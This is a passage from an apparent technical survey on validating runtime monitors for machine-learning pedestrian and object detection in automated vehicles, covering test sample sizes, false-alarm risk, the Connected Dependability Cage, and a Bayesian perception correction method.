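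Testing the monitor separately does not save much data. To directly support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians are both undetected and unflagged, engineers need about 3,000 pedestrians with no such case. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10 detector failures takes 29 failures, all flagged. A detector that misses 1 in 100 pedestrians needs about 2,900 pedestrians to produce that many failures. The separate test saves much data only if engineers can produce failures deliberately, for example in a simulator, and those failures resemble the ones on the road.

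Burton and Herd distinguish uncertainty that statistics can measure from doubts about whether the evidence is complete and whether engineers understand the situation that produced it. FAME's confidence interval reflects the small number of failures, but no confidence interval can establish that simulated rain resembles real rain.

### False alarms as a hazard

An alarm prevents harm only if the vehicle can do something safe in the time left. A needless alarm can also cause harm. In Hawkins's example, a car that stops for a nonexistent stop sign risks being hit from behind, and unpredictable behaviour can provoke other drivers to overtake suddenly.

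Hawkins therefore sets limits on both kinds of error. The detector must recognise a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres, and may report a nonexistent one in at most about 1% of frames. At ten frames per second, the second limit would still allow a false report every ten seconds on average, so the vehicle has to combine several frames before it acts. If engineers apply the 95% requirement as an average over all signs, a detector could meet it by recognising 19 of 20 equally visible signs in every frame and never recognising the twentieth.

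Needless alarms can cancel a monitor's benefit. In an invented example, a detector makes one dangerous error every 10,000 km, and one in ten of these errors would lead to a crash. A monitor that catches 80% of these errors in time prevents 0.08 crashes per 10,000 km. If each needless emergency stop has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an equally serious crash, 80 such stops per 10,000 km cause as many crashes as the monitor prevents. This equals one needless stop every 125 km and a precision of about 1%. A gentler response, such as slowing down, would make needless alarms less dangerous but might not prevent every crash.

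### The Connected Dependability Cage

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe an architecture that links different alarms to different responses. It has two monitors:

- The Function Monitor compares the objects reported by several perception networks that use different sensors. It checks only a safe zone around the car, whose size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. If one network's report deviates too far, the system excludes that network and combines the others.
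- The Anomaly Monitor looks for scenes unlike the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a simpler program without machine learning, which groups lidar points and matches them to basic shapes, such as cylinders for pedestrians.

If neither response is enough, the car makes an emergency stop or a remote operator takes over. Both monitors also save the sensor data for retraining.

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. To test the Function Monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network detected a truck, but the lidar network detected no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

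In the test of the Anomaly Monitor, a person lay on the road in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the detector on the recorded data, it recognised the lying person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows that the recording and retraining work, but because the second test repeated the situation from the first, it does not show whether the detector would recognise someone lying in a different position or on a different road. Without the alarm, the car would also depend on the detector alone to notice such a person.

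These two staged situations give no error rates, and Aslam and colleagues present them as a qualitative test. They did not test the switch to the simpler program. They also used only two perception networks, so a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which. Three networks would allow a majority vote, but if two of them missed the same pedestrian, the vote would reject the one that was right.

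### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, from September 2026, Miao, Darir and Mitra propose a response that needs no alarm threshold. Their simulated car follows another car and keeps to its lane. Perception networks estimate the gap to the car ahead, the offset from the lane's centre and the heading. The correction has three steps:

1. Before operation, the researchers collect about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true values in 20 kinds of weather. They train a Bayesian neural network on them, whose weights are random, so that repeated runs give different answers.
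2. During operation, the program runs this network many times on the current estimate and obtains a set of states the car might really be in.
3. It picks the riskiest of these states from which the car can still stay safe, and the controller acts as if that state were true.

For example, if the estimated gap is 40 metres but the plausible gaps range from 31 to 43 metres, the car would brake as if the gap were 31 metres.

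The researchers prove that the car stays safe under certain conditions. One is that the set always contains the true state. Another is that any action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe. This second condition is plausible for braking but doubtful for steering. A car near the left edge of its lane has to steer right, but steering right could push a car near the right edge out of the lane, so if both positions are plausible, acting on the riskier one may be wrong.

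They tested the method on all 54 combinations of three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, every run was safe. With the real perception networks, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs (73%) safe. These 33 runs took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the correction reduced availability only slightly.

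Miao, Darir and Mitra attribute the other 12 failures to true states outside the predicted set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the proof did not apply to about one estimate in eleven. The choice of controller also seems to matter, since nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, on the same roads and in the same weather. A recovery rate measured with one controller may therefore not hold for a vehicle that uses another.

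The method also needs an existing estimate that it can correct. The researchers show a foggy scene in which the detector misses the car ahead, but they do not explain what gap the program uses when the detector reports no car.

### Readable reasons and measured error rates

Costa de Araujo and colleagues argue that readable concepts make a safety case easier to assess, because an assessor can trace a wrong label to a concept and from there to a written requirement. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, similarly say that a lack of explainability makes failures harder to trace and limits safety validation, though they do not consider it directly hazardous. One of their safety goals is that engineers can monitor and trace perception failures.

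The opposing view is that only measured error rates should count. A vehicle is no safer because an engineer can later read the reason for an alarm, and that reason may be wrong if a score called "leg" responds to something other than legs. By this standard, an opaque monitor that catches 90% of a detector's errors is better than a readable one that catches 40% with the same number of false alarms.

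Burton and Herd argue that a safety case needs both quantitative evidence and qualitative argument, because every measured rate depends on assumptions that cannot be checked by measurement. Readable rules can help an assessor check some of these assumptions. For example, an assessor can tell from the traffic-sign rules alone that they will never catch a roadwork sign whose symbol the model has missed. Engineers would probably discover such a blind spot in a monitor based on activation statistics only if a failure that exposed it occurred in a test.

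This helps to identify the types of error a monitor can catch. Burton and Herd also ask for the proportion of errors it catches, which still has to be counted. A manufacturer that cannot collect 300 failures could use readable rules to decide which failures to produce deliberately, but it could not claim a miss rate below 1% from the rules alone.
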